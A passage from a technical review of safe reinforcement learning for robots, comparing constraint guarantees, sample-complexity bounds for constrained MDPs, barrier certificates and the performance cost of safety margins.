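Some of the disagreement is hard to see because the approaches use similar terms for different guarantees. In Liu, Li and Yang (2026), *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, a "zero-violation" policy is one whose expected cost does not exceed the limit, even though single runs may exceed it. The barrier certificates that Samari and colleagues review are stricter. For a system without randomness, they show that every run from the permitted starting states avoids the unsafe region, and for a random system they limit the probability of reaching it. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) aims for safety under unknown dynamics from a handful of samples. For high-dimensional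 nonlinear robots with general policies, Vignola and colleagues leave limits on every step to future work.

A low average risk over time can also be misleading. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at step t is 0.01/√t. It starts at 1 percent and averages only 0.002 percent over a million steps. But the risks add up to about 20, so a catastrophe is almost certain at some point. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of avoiding it altogether.

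The confidence level is a further gap, because it is not part of the budget. Suppose a theorem limits a robot to 0.01 expected contacts per run with 99 percent confidence, and a run can contain at most 100 contacts. In the remaining 1 percent of cases the theorem sets no limit. Before they collect any data, the engineers can therefore rule out only an average above

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 1.01 contacts per run.

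Lowering the budget to 0.001 would barely change this figure, whereas raising the confidence would.

Constraining expected cost is more suitable for wear or light contact with tyres than for harm to people. The people who bear the harms should decide which ones may be averaged. Experiments cannot settle that, but they could show how much the choice matters in practice. As and colleagues report their costs as a mean and a standard error, so readers cannot distinguish slight contact in every run from one severe crash. Readers could tell these apart if teams also published the worst run and the share of runs over the limit.

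### How much performance caution should cost

A robot that never moves satisfies almost any constraint, so every useful method must accept some risk or reduce uncertainty. The best way to recover lost performance depends on what caused the loss.

When the loss comes from a wide range for μ, data can recover most of it, often at little risk. For example, an emergency stop from 1 m/s measures μ at the spot where the robot brakes. The stop takes at most 0.17 m on any floor in the range, and 0.20 m on the oily floor, which is outside the range.

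ActSafe is one of several methods that collect such data safely. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also explores only with policies that are safe under every model not yet ruled out, and it needs finitely many samples to reduce the uncertainty below a chosen tolerance. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) addresses the harder case where the model is initially too uncertain for any action to pass the safety check. With high probability, its algorithm gathers enough data for an action to pass the check before the system reaches the edge of the safe region.

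Caution can even speed up learning. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies a linear system with constraints, where a safe controller often has to respond nonlinearly. The variation in its responses reveals the dynamics without added random actions. Caution can also raise the reward, as it did for SPiDR on the real race car.

Some caution comes from the mathematics, and removing it takes a better proof rather than more data. A tube computed as if a constant drift could change sign at every step is too wide, even when the engineers know the drift's exact range. Barrier certificates have a similar weakness, and Samari and colleagues stress that failing to find one implies nothing about whether the system is safe. The value of the usual certificate must never rise during a run. A relaxed certificate can rise slightly for up to k −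 1 steps, as long as it has no net rise over k steps, so it can be used to verify some safe systems that cannot be verified with the usual one.

Insisting on the exact limit also has a price in data. Liu and colleagues study problems with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, with a reward and a cost of at most 1 per step. To come within ε of the best reward while exceeding the cost limit by at most ε, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² runs. To meet the limit exactly, it needs about

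SAH⁵ / (ε² ζ²),

where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

The extra factor of (H/ζ)² arises because the algorithm has to aim below the limit by some margin Δ to be sure of meeting it. Using the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of runs and the best policy in the rest lowers the expected cost by at least Δ and loses at most HΔ/ζ of reward. To keep this loss below ε, the algorithm can use a margin of at most εζ/H, so it has to estimate costs to within εζ/H. The number of runs it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

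For H = 100, the factor is 100 if ζ = 10 and 10,000 if ζ = 1. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved a matching lower bound for a closely related setting in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), so a better algorithm cannot avoid this factor in general. In practice ζ is hard to estimate, as *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes. Any positive lower bound on ζ can be used instead, but using half the true value quadruples the number of runs. The formulas apply to small problems with finitely many states, but in other problems too, exactly satisfying a constraint that almost no policy can satisfy probably takes a lot of data, and relaxing the limit slightly may greatly reduce the amount.

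A better simulator is the best remedy when engineers know which effect is missing and it varies with the situation. During the 0.1-second brake delay, the robot travels 0.2 m at 2 m/s but only 0.05 m at 0.5 m/s. A fixed margin of 0.2 m would be 0.15 m too large at the lower speed, while a simulator with the delay lets the policy adjust. When no policy can meet SPiDR's penalised budget, As and colleagues see improving the simulator and learning safely on the robot as the only two options. Their penalty can exclude policies that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and a narrower, more accurate family of simulators would allow some of them.

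A larger margin is the best choice when engineers cannot name the missing effect, or when the margin adds little time. Suppose the robot creeps at 0.2 m/s after braking. Increasing D from 0.68 m to 0.82 m, enough for the oily floor, then adds about 0.63 seconds per trip. If a collision causes an hour of downtime, the larger margin saves time overall when more than one stop in about 5,700 is on oil. This calculation needs an estimate of how often the robot leaves the assumed range, which worst-case methods do not require. Few people would weigh a collision with a person against seconds of delay, and lowering the speed is probably better than calculating that trade-off.

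Published comparisons do not yet show which method sacrifices the least reward for a given level of safety, partly because teams tune the methods unequally, as with RAMU and SPiDR on the Go1. A fair test would give every method the same robot, the same real data and the same tuning effort, then compare rewards at equal measured violation rates. It would also have to include a change that no team knew about in advance, such as a payload or a patch of oil, because a method that stays safe with little loss of reward within the assumed range may do so by using a margin that is too small for conditions outside it.
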